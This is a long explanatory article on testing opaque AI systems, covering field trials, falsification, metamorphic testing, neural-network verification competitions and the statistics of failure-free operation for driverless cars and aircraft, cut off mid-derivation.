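# Testing opaque AI systems: field trials, falsification, limit exploration and metamorphic testing

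## Why opaque systems have to be tested by observation

An AI system is opaque if people cannot predict or check its behaviour by examining its inner workings. Most AI systems in wide use, from chatbots to the software that steers driverless cars, are opaque because they rely on large neural networks. An engineer can inspect every number in such a network and still not know how it will respond to an untried input. Much of what people know about these systems therefore comes from running them and observing what they do. The system under test, as engineers call it, may be a single model or the whole product that contains it.

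### What makes a neural network opaque

A neural network is a mesh of simple processing elements with weighted links between them. Each element combines the values that reach it, applies a non-linear function to the result and passes the output on. The weights are not set by hand but by a training program, which adjusts them over a great many examples until the network's outputs match the examples well enough. The pedestrian detector in a car, for example, is a network that takes a camera image and outputs the position of each person in it. Its makers trained it on pictures in which human workers had marked the pedestrians, without ever writing down what a person looks like.

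A conventional program's rules are written in readable code, so a reviewer can find the line that sets the braking distance and compare it with the specification. A reviewer can't check the detector this way, because it has no line for "a person in a raincoat". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is a word-for-word adoption of TR 24028:2020, a technical report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It traces most product failures to the specification phase and describes how machine learning worsens the problem. Whoever builds a system has to interpret the specification and may read it differently from its writer. Training adds another gap between the specification and the system, because the finished algorithm relies on concepts that the training process derived from data.

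Small changes to an input can also alter the output unexpectedly. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020) define an adversarial example as an input, made by slightly perturbing one that works, for which the model gives a wrong result with high confidence. For example, the detector might correctly mark a pedestrian in a photograph, but report an empty road after a change too slight for a human to notice. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), the technical report TR 24029-1, treats such errors as built-in malfunctions of deep networks and notes that the known countermeasures are only partly effective. Testers therefore can't assume that a network that passes on two similar images will pass on an image between them, the way an engineer can assume that a bridge that holds under ten tonnes and under thirty will hold under twenty.

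*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) covers systems in which software and physical parts interact over time, such as cars and aircraft. It defines a black box as a system whose model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. A large neural network meets that definition even when every weight can be inspected. Analysts can prove some properties of small networks from their weights, but Corso, Moss and colleagues consider networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for this.

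The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists three forms of opaqueness. The model is opaque when humans cannot easily interpret its decision procedure. The data are opaque when outsiders cannot find out what data the system uses and where they came from, which makes the system's behaviour as a whole opaque to them. The organisation around the system is opaque when it does not disclose how it collects data, develops the system or acts on the results, and the system is then opaque to its users even if the model is perfectly interpretable.

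These forms of opacity affect different people. The car maker's own engineers know which cities the training pictures came from and who chose the confidence level at which the car brakes, but they have no readable account of the network. An accident investigator may have none of this information. Publishing the data and the working practices would help the investigator a good deal but would hardly help the engineers. Both can learn something about the car's behaviour from driving it towards a dummy on a test track.

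Observation also helps people predict what a system will do. According to the same standards text, people can trust a system if they can infer what it will do in a given situation, even if they cannot explain why. For healthcare, finance and criminal justice, *Beyond Explainability* (2025) recommends combining explanation with validation of what systems actually do. Prediction from past behaviour assumes that the system stays the same, but one that keeps learning after release or receives a software update may no longer behave as it did when testers observed it.

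### Verification, validation and the oracle problem

Testers can verify a product or validate it. Verification means confirming, through objective evidence, that the product fulfils its specified requirements. Validation means confirming that it fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use.

Suppose the specification requires the detector to find 99 of every 100 standing adults within 40 metres in daylight. A detector could meet that requirement, and so pass verification, but fail validation because it overlooks people in wheelchairs, whom the specification omits. The less a specification covers, the more testers have to rely on validation, and specifications for learned systems often leave a lot out.

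Validation must also cover more than the network. Corso and colleagues give the example requirement that "the test vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians", which involves the pedestrians as much as the vehicle. A detector that marks every pedestrian correctly but half a second late may still perform badly in a moving car, even if it does well on photographs. Testers can find that out only by testing the car together with its surroundings and the people in them, on a road or in a simulator.

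Either kind of check requires a way to tell a right output from a wrong one. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, calls a procedure that does this a test oracle. A program that squares numbers has a trivial oracle, which checks that the output *o* equals *i*² for an input *i*. An hour of video from a drive at dusk, at 30 frames a second, gives the detector 108,000 frames, and no list exists of where the pedestrians are in them, so someone has to look. In some frames, two careful people will disagree about whether the dark shape behind the bus is a person or a bin. The difficulty of knowing the correct output, and so whether a test passed, is called the oracle problem. ISO/IEC's testing guidelines name it as the main challenge in testing AI-based systems.

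Barr and colleagues make the idea precise using a ground truth *G*, an oracle that always gives the right answer but that nobody has except in trivial cases. A practical oracle *D* is sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, so that *D*(*a*) implies *G*(*a*), where *D*(*a*) and *G*(*a*) mean that the respective oracle accepts behaviour *a*. It is complete if it accepts all correct behaviour, so that *G*(*a*) implies *D*(*a*). Test oracles cannot in general be both, so testers use partial ones. For instance, a check that the detector's software did not crash accepts every correct run, but it also accepts a run in which the detector missed a child. Where no automatic oracle will work, the last resort is a human judge, who has informal expectations and domain knowledge but limited time.

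Even an undisputed failure means less in an AI system than in ordinary software. A programmer who finds a bug in a payroll program fixes the faulty line. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, fixing a failed functional test in an AI system can be unnecessary or impossible, and a system with variable results may still be useful for its purpose. Missing a pedestrian in one blurred frame doesn't make a detector unfit for use, because it gets thirty frames a second. Testers want to know how often it misses people, in what conditions, and whether the car hits anyone as a result.

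### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

The 2021 ISO/IEC report sorts the ways of answering such questions into three groups. Because the report is about robustness, a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances, it pairs each group with a further question about what happens when conditions change.

| Kind of method | What it rests on | Question it answers | Question when conditions change |
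|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Mathematical measurement on datasets, with a stated level of confidence | Does the system reach a target threshold? | How far does the measured performance move? |
| Formal | Mathematical proof over a domain | Can one prove that the property holds throughout the domain of use? | Do the new conditions still lie inside the domain of the proof? |
| Empirical | Experiment, observation and expert judgement | How far does the property hold in the scenario tested? | Does it still hold in other scenarios? |

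For the pedestrian detector, a statistical method would measure the share of pedestrians it finds in a fixed set of labelled photographs. A formal method would aim to prove that no change of brightness within stated bounds makes it miss the pedestrian in a given photograph. An empirical method would put it in a car at dusk and have people observe what it does.

Two of these three kinds of method, statistical and empirical, rest on observation. ISO/IEC separate them because they differ in reproducibility. Anyone with the same dataset can repeat a statistical calculation and get the same measures. Empirical methods also yield data that testers can analyse statistically, but the results may not be reproducible because they include subjective assessment. ISO/IEC conclude that evaluators usually need both.

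The remark fits some empirical methods much better than others. Two experts riding in the same car may disagree about whether it braked too sharply, and no one can repeat the drive in exactly the same traffic. But if a search in a simulator finds a collision, a second team with the same software and settings can usually replay it exactly, and whether the car hit the pedestrian is not a matter of opinion. People use their judgement earlier, when they choose the requirement, build the simulator and decide how long to search.

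The two technical reports list different empirical methods. ISO/IEC's robustness report lists field trials, a posteriori testing (judging outputs after the system has produced them) and benchmarking. The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists metamorphic testing, expert panels that review the results, and benchmarking on carefully designed datasets. It covers field trials separately, as a remedy for the difference between test environments and actual operating conditions, with examples including facial recognition, driverless cars, farming software and tutoring systems. It also describes A/B testing, in which the developer compares versions of a system by giving them to different users. Both reports classify benchmarking as empirical although it uses a fixed dataset and produces a score, so the distinction between empirical and statistical methods is loose.

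Falsification comes from control engineering, where people needed assurance about industrial systems that are often too large and complex for exhaustive formal verification, according to *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (Waga, 2020). Practitioners turned to lighter methods that do not cover every case, including searches that use optimisation to find bugs. In the notation of Corso and colleagues, falsification looks for a sequence of environmental disturbances *x* such that the resulting course of events *f*(*x*) violates ψ, the property that the system should have.

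Limit exploration comes from software testing. Many faults sit near boundaries, where a program begins to treat its inputs differently. If a ticket machine charges child fares below the age of 16, testing ages 15 and 16 is more likely to reveal a fault than testing 9 and 40. Testers normally find such boundaries in the specification. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) introduced an approach for programs whose specification is incomplete or missing. Testers measure how much the output changes for a small change in input, and look for places where the ratio of the two changes is large. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) introduced an algorithm for this search that needs neither a specification nor access to the code, and that gives testers candidate pairs of inputs on either side of a boundary. Makers of physical equipment also test for limits. The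 Bureau of Indian Standards text mentions climatic chambers and vibration and shock tests, which show a robot's operating limits.

### The four methods

In a field trial, testers use a new system in the real situations it is meant for, sometimes with a restricted group of users, and record what happens. Cars with the pedestrian detector would drive on public roads while engineers logged every person it missed and every time the car braked for a pedestrian who wasn't there.

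Falsification is a search for a counterexample, an input or run in which the system violates a stated requirement. For example, the requirement might be that a self-driving car never hits a pedestrian who steps out at least 40 metres ahead. A search program would vary the pedestrian's speed, the lighting and the parked cars in a simulator until a collision occurred or time ran out.

In limit exploration, testers find where a system's performance fails by making the conditions increasingly difficult or severe. For example, they might thicken the fog on a test track step by step and note the visibility at which a detector starts to miss a dummy 40 metres away.

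Metamorphic testing runs a system on two or more related inputs and checks a metamorphic relation, a property that must hold between the outputs if the system is correct. For example, if testers flip a street photograph left to right, a system that detects people should mark the same people in mirrored positions.

Each method gets round the oracle problem differently. In a field trial, anyone can recognise a collision, though a near miss may need an expert. Falsification has a computer check one stated requirement instead of judging whether the behaviour is correct overall. In the fog test, the testers know the right answer because they put the dummy there themselves. The mirrored photograph needs the least knowledge, because nobody has to know how many people are in it. However, a detector that misses the same child in both versions still passes. In the terms of Barr and colleagues, a metamorphic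 relation makes an oracle that is complete but not sound, because a violation proves that something is wrong, but agreement can mean either that both answers are right or that both are wrong.

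## What dataset statistics and formal proofs can establish

### What a test score measures

Suppose a team runs the pedestrian detector on 10,000 labelled photographs, each showing one person, and it finds 9,800 of them. The observed rate *p* is 98%. Another 10,000 photographs from the same source would have produced a slightly different score, so statisticians put a confidence interval around it. For *n* photographs, the usual approximation to a 95% interval is

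*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Here the square root is √(0.98 × 0.02/10,000) = 0.0014, so the interval extends 0.27 percentage points either side of 98%, from about 97.7% to 98.3%. If the team repeated the exercise many times with new photographs, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the detector's true rate. Halving the width takes four times as many photographs. If a system has made no mistakes, the formula wrongly gives a width of zero, so testers use a different bound.

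The interval accounts only for error from random sampling. It also depends on four assumptions, which the team can't check from the score.

One assumption is that the photographs are independent of each other. They might not be if the team took 100 frames from each of 100 drives, because one drive in heavy rain could produce 100 misses for the same reason. In the extreme case, where all the frames from a drive succeed or fail together, the team has effectively tested only 100 cases. For 98 successes in 100, the Wilson interval, which is suited to small samples, runs from about 93% to 99.4%.

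The photographs must also come from the same distribution as the scenes in which people will use the detector, so that each kind of scene appears as often in the test as it does on the road. Engineers call a mismatch between the two "distribution shift". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a traffic-sign classifier trained on German signs. It scored 96.45% on German test images, 88.17% on Belgian ones and 81.50% on Chinese ones, even though its developers had removed the foreign signs that had no German equivalent. A larger German test set would have narrowed the interval around 96.45%, but it would not have revealed the lower accuracy on Belgian and Chinese signs.

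Distribution shift can occur when only the proportions of familiar inputs change. ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), the draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3, gives the example of a German speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women but used where 80% of speakers are men. If the recogniser got 96.5% of men's sentences right and 99.5% of women's, it would score 98% in the test and 97.1% in use, which is below the interval calculated above, even though the network is the same. The draft's remedy is for operators to keep measuring after release. They would regularly collect data that represent actual use and apply the same thresholds as before, checking more often where the risk is higher.

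The labels have to be correct too. If the people who labeled the photographs got 1% of them wrong, a perfect detector would score about 99%. A detector that had learned the same mistakes from its training data could score higher than the perfect one.

The fourth assumption is that no test items were in the training data. Suppose half of the 10,000 photographs were, and the detector got all of those right. Then it found 4,800 of the 5,000 people in the new photographs, a rate of 96%. Deleting exact copies won't solve this, because two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are different files that show the same person in nearly the same place. Under ISO's draft, test data should be independent of the training data in meaning, as far as practical.

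### How an average can hide a failing group

Even when all four assumptions hold, 98% is an average. The 10,000 photographs might divide like this:

| People in the photographs | Number | Found | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 100 | 40 | 40% | 30% to 50% |
| Everyone else | 9,900 | 9,760 | 98.6% | 98.4% to 98.8% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,800 | 98% | 97.7% to 98.3% |

The detector misses most wheelchair users, but they make up only 1% of the test, so these misses hardly affect the overall result. The draft standard requires testers to judge each part of the domain (the set of inputs the system is meant for) against its own threshold. If they divide the data into regions, they must justify the division.

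That works for groups that somebody thought to record in the labels. It is harder when failures depend on combinations of attributes, such as a wheelchair user at dusk in rain. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so a set of 10,000 photographs averages fewer than ten per combination, too few for a usefully narrow interval.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that even the most accurate networks can have adversarial examples. Ordinary photographs rarely contain the exact pixel patterns that fool a network, so testing on a random sample of them is unlikely to reveal the problem. Ruling out adversarial examples for a given image requires reasoning about all the possible changes to it at once.

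### How a proof works

*Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023) describes how analysts define a mathematical model of the system, write the requirement as a mathematical statement, and then apply a formal method to both. The result is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer.

A formal proof about a network that computes a function *f* usually shows that for every input *x* in a set *X*, the output *f*(*x*) has a property ψ. The most common example is local robustness, where *X* contains one photograph and every version of it in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount ε, and ψ is the property that the label stays the same.

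A network small enough to work through by hand shows where the difficulty lies. It has one input *x*, between 0.9 and 1.1, and two inner elements:

*h*₁ = max(0, 2*x* − 1)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 1)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

The function max(0, *z*), known as a ReLU, is a common choice for the non-linear step in a network. The analyst wants to prove that *y* is always above 0.75.

Abstract interpretation replaces the individual values with a simple shape that is certain to contain them all. The simplest shape is an interval. Since *x* lies in [0.9, 1.1], 2*x* − 1 lies in [0.8, 1.2], and so does *h*₁. *x* − 1 lies in [−0.1, 0.1], so *h*₂ lies in [0, 0.1]. These intervals guarantee that *y* is at least 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and at most 1.2 − 0 = 1.2.

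The true range is narrower. Up to *x* = 1, *h*₂ is zero and *y* = 2*x* − 1, which rises from 0.8 to 1. Above that, *y* = (2*x* − 1) − (*x* − 1) = *x*, which rises from 1 to 1.1. So *y* stays within [0.8, 1.1] and the claim is true. Interval arithmetic can't prove it because it combines the smallest *h*₁, at *x* = 0.9, with the largest *h*₂, at *x* = 1.1, and no single input produces both.

One way to recover the lost information is to split the input range at 1 and repeat the calculation. The lower half gives [0.8, 1] for *y* and the upper half gives [0.9, 1.2]. Both ranges lie above 0.75, which completes the proof. Verification tools automate this with a procedure called branch and bound, which keeps splitting the problem until every piece is settled or time runs out.

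Another way is to track how each value depends on *x*, which the CROWN method does by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. In the example, *h*₂ never rises above the line 0.5(*x* − 0.9), so *y* is at least (2*x* − 1) − 0.5(*x* − 0.9) = 1.5*x* − 0.55. This bound is smallest at *x* = 0.9, where it equals 0.8, so the claim follows without any splitting.

A solver instead searches for an input that breaks the rule. For each ReLU, it checks two cases, one in which the ReLU outputs zero and one in which it passes its input on unchanged. In the example, *h*₁ is always positive, so only *h*₂ has two cases to check. If *x* is at most 1, then *y* ≤ 0.75 would require *x* ≤ 0.875, which is outside the range. If *x* is at least 1, then *y* ≤ 0.75 would require *x* ≤ 0.75, which is a contradiction. Neither case allows a counterexample, which proves the claim.

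Two cases are easy to check, but a network with 300 ReLUs could have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, or about 10⁹⁰. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that the robustness problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that always reaches an answer may therefore need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Bounding methods that don't split the problem into cases are much faster but may return "unknown", and the bounds from interval arithmetic get looser as networks get deeper. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval arithmetic for part of the CROWN calculation, the bounds changed by less than a millionth in their shallowest network and by as much as 792 in their deepest.

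### How far the tools reach

Since 2020, researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for "unknown". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 sets of problems in the main track, and the 2026 edition had 24.

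The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the bounding and splitting described above. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A third of those instances came from one set, safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). Without that set the share falls to 91%. The results varied a good deal between sets:

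| Set | Networks | Property to prove | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Drone controller, 275 parameters | The controller is stable within a region of states | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance, 13,000 parameters | The advice meets stated rules | 186 of 186 |
| ViT | Small vision transformers, 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | The label survives tiny changes to all pixels | 123 of 200 |
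| CIFAR-100 | Image classifiers, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | The label survives small changes to the image | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classifier, 138 million parameters | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

The largest network in the table, VGGNet16, was easier to verify than the small transformers, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. In some of the VGGNet16 problems, only one pixel may vary. In the ViT set, every pixel may vary by up to 1/255, the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image, and transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. The ViT set also excludes images that a simple method could already handle, so the score of 123 out of 200 applies to hard cases and is not the share of all images for which a proof is possible.

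Networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six image classifiers trained specifically so that tools can prove things about them. One of the best classified 83.54% of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove the answer robust for 66.04%, with ε at 2/255. When the developers trained the same design for ε = 8/255, the figures were 57.19% and 35.49%. Each proof is certain for its own image, but the 66.04% is a statistic from a sample of 10,000 images. As an estimate for new images, it has a margin of error of about 0.9 points and depends on the same four assumptions as any other test score.

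Verification tools are software and have bugs. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which had a single case. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can expose a false proof only when another tool produces a counterexample. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 ViT instances, 77 more than the winner. It received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample, but that doesn't establish that the extra 77 proofs are valid. Some sets of problems now have answers known in advance, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. These safeguards matter more as tools become quicker to write. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

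Many verification methods assume exact real numbers, but computer chips round them, so a proof about the mathematics may not hold for the program that runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) introduced 912 pieces of code with known answers to test verification tools that handle rounded arithmetic directly.

Language models are much harder to verify. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words and parts of words), so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible texts of eight tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may, in the worst case, have to try every text up to the chosen length. Verifiers that analyse the model's internal workings can avoid this, but so far only for tiny changes to the numbers that represent the text. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*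 (2026) tested whether GPT-2's choice of next token would stay the same under such changes. At a change of 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 samples. These certificates are not strict proofs, because they rely on a safety multiplier that the researchers raised from 1.5 to 2 after the smaller value let errors through.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the specified property over the chosen set of inputs. According to ISO's 2023 standard, a local guarantee doesn't extend to other samples in the dataset. For example, a proof that the detector finds the pedestrian in one photograph under every brightness change of up to 10% doesn't show that it will find the pedestrian in another photograph. If the property requires only that the answer stay the same, a detector that always misses the pedestrian satisfies it, as it would with the mirrored photographs.

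The sets are often physically tiny. One group of problems in the 2026 competition concerned recognising objects from a camera that moves around a room. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties, for camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

"Safe around pedestrians" is hard to state as a formal property. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) illustrates the problem with an animal classifier. Proving the classifier correct would require a mathematical definition of which pictures show a dog and which show a cat, and such a definition would probably make the network unnecessary. Similarly, no formula over pixel values identifies all the images that contain a pedestrian. Safety also depends on the car's brakes, the road surface and what the pedestrian does next, so the property would have to include a model of each.

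Researchers instead prove narrower properties. The 2026 competition included a simplified version of YOLO, an object detector, with images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The property to prove was that, after a small change to the image, at least one of the network's boxes still identifies the same object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 instances. This property isn't enough for a car's detector, because it allows any number of extra boxes around people who aren't there, and each could make the car brake.

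Attaching a second network that generates the images can bring proofs closer to physical requirements. The competition included a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera pictures. It was joined to an image generator, so the inputs became the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 of these instances. This setup lets the analyst write a requirement about positions and angles, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. Observation is needed to check whether a real taxiway in fog looks like any of them.

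### Where proof is practical

Advocates of formal methods reply that testing leaves a worse gap than proof does. Vorobyov and Ilyushin call standard testing fundamentally insufficient where errors are intolerable, because a test checks one input while a proof covers every input in a set. Their logic is correct, since the next input could still fail after a million successful runs, whereas a valid proof rules out that failure for the whole set. The proof's practical value depends on whether the set analysts can describe matches the inputs that matter in use.

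Rules for small controllers can often be stated precisely enough to prove or disprove. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers describing the aircraft's situation, and a rule about them can refer directly to quantities such as distance and speed. Testing every combination of 100 values for each input would take 10 billion runs and still leave gaps between the values. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, under a limit of about two minutes each. When researchers first attempted these problems, some took days and some never finished.

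Stability proofs for controllers also cover whole regions of states, but they need a model of how the machine moves. In the drone example, that model is itself a small network trained to imitate a drone's motion. The proof applies to the imitated motion, so engineers still need to check how closely a real drone follows it.

Proof can also help with a large system if it applies to a small part that monitors the rest. The safeNLP networks are meant as filters of this kind. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with risky medical questions. A large language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the small network classifies. To define the input set, the designers rephrased a sentence several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting lists. α,β-CROWN proved that the network gives the right label throughout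 the box in 418 cases and found counterexamples in the other 662. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) takes a similar approach to chatbot filters and obtains exact guarantees by analysing only the final classifying layer.

The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers. A counterexample may be a point in the box that corresponds to no actual sentence. Real sentences may also fall outside every box, and the guarantee doesn't apply to them. If the designers drew no box that contains "is there a person typing this?", for example, the only way to learn whether the filter recognises the question is to try it.

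## How much failure-free operation a safety claim needs

In 2013 the United States had about one road death for every 92 million miles driven. If the maker of a driverless car reports a million miles of road trials without a death, a regulator can learn almost nothing about the car's death rate, because a fleet as dangerous as ordinary traffic would have had a 99% chance of the same result.

### The zero-failure bound

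Let *r* be the probability of a death in any one mile. If *r* never changes and each mile is independent of the others, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For small *r* this is almost exactly exp(−*rn*), which is 37% when *rn* = 1 and 5% when *rn* is about 3. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, a fleet therefore needs

*n* = ln(20)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*

clean miles. That is about three times the average distance between deaths at rate *r*.

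In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this bound to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million clean miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so they need much less driving:

| Event | US rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles to show a rate no worse than the US rate | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
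|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The 95% means that a fleet exactly as dangerous as ordinary traffic would pass the test one time in twenty. The probability that a passing fleet is safer than ordinary traffic need not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely that was before the test.

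### Deaths during the test, and small improvements

A real fleet may well have a death before it reaches 275 million miles. At a rate of *r* deaths per mile, the expected number of deaths in *n* miles is *m* = *rn*. The probability of at most one death is then exp(−*m*)(1 + *m*), and the probability of at most two is exp(−*m*)(1 + *m* + *m*²/2). These probabilities fall to 5% at *m* = 4.74 and *m* = 6.30, respectively. At the US rate, one death therefore raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths to about 578 million.

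The maker has to fix the distance in advance. Suppose it plans a trial of 275 million miles, records one death, and then extends the trial to 435 million. A fleet with exactly the US death rate would have two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing would rise from 5% to about 7.6%.

Showing that a car is somewhat better than human drivers takes much longer. Suppose its true death rate is 20% below theirs. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the cars about 43. Chance alone moves a count of 43 up or down by six or seven, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to be significant at the 95% level. About half the time, the cars would have more than 43 deaths and the gap would be too small to be significant. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet needs 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting the 20% improvement, and 215 billion for an improvement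 of 5%.

They call these figures optimistic because the calculation assumes that the human fatality rate is known and constant. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and it could fall further during the test.

### Rates near one in a billion per hour

Aviation rules are stricter, allowing a critical aircraft system fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that this rate gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The limit is hardly excessive, since each aircraft has many systems that could fail. Yet demonstrating it with the zero-failure bound requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of operation for a single copy.

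Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method closes this gap. Their example is ten times stricter, with a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

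Testers could instead fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and at ten inputs per second the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

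Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so removing one makes little difference. In one command and control system, the average time between failures grew 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold.

Testers can also try to run the software faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day could meet the target in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. That doesn't help with flight control, which handles ten or more inputs every second.

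Computers have become much cheaper since then, and a developer can now run many simulated copies at once. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at the debate and accept that this makes very long tests feasible. But they point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the oracle are trustworthy. If the oracle overlooks one kind of crash, running more simulated hours will not reveal it. They also deny that they set a fixed limit on what testing can prove, since the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

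### Predicting the next clean period

An operator deciding whether to keep a system running may care less about its failure rate than about the chance that it will run another thousand hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini calculated this chance with Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior (the probabilities assigned to possible failure rates before the test) and updates it with the results.

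Take a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible. After *t*₀ clean hours, each rate λ has a weight proportional to exp(−λ*t*₀), the chance that a system with that rate would have got so far. Averaging exp(−λ*t*), the chance of *t* further clean hours, over these weights gives

*P*(*t* more clean hours) = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

Under a flat prior, a system that has run for some period without failure has a 50% chance of running for the same period again without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has a 50% chance of another 1,000, a 91% chance of another 100, and a 9% chance of another 10,000. A 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion to have been observed already. In Littlewood and Strigini's view, disputes over whether a flat prior really represents ignorance do not remove a gap of several orders of magnitude.

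The same reasoning suggests answering the infeasibility argument by claiming less at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for airliners. Flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000 flights, compared with 100 million or more over the lifetime of an aircraft type. But a regulator can begin by asking for confidence in only the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without failures, they become evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

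With a flat prior, the formula gives a 90% chance of a clean next stage if that stage is one ninth as long as all the clean operation so far. After 1,000 clean flights, a regulator who wants that chance at each stage can allow 111 more, then 123, and so on. The risk at each stage is only 10%, but the chance of getting from 1,000 flights to 100 million without a failure is 1 in 100,000. The 2014 paper therefore also relies on some confidence that the software has no faults. If an assessor is 90% sure it has none, the chance of failure-free operation never falls below 90%, however long the software runs.

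In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) adapt the idea to driverless cars. They calculate a "confidence horizon", the number of miles a fleet can still drive before the chance of an accident exceeds an accepted limit. A bigger fleet reaches the horizon sooner. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, 1,000 cars reach a horizon of 50 million miles in a year, while 10,000 cars reach it in about five weeks. The maker can keep the risk within the limit by adding cars more slowly.

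### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a car before it reaches the road, so a flat prior is too pessimistic. But they can rarely justify a complete prior, because that means assigning a probability to every range of failure rates. With conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the beliefs they can defend and assume the worst about everything else. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this method to Kalra and Paddock's problem in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

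Before any road testing, the assessor states a partial belief. In the main example, the assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, which means a death rate of at most ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile.

Infinitely many priors fit that statement, so the next step is to find the one that leaves the least confidence after *n* clean miles. That prior puts 90% at exactly ε, because a car with that rate is less likely to produce a clean record than any safer car. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate *p* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, because the cars that are only slightly too dangerous are the most likely of the dangerous ones to produce a clean record.

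Finally, the assessor updates this worst prior with the test results. The odds in favour of the safe car start at 9 to 1, and *n* clean miles multiply them by exp((*p* − ε)*n*). Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so

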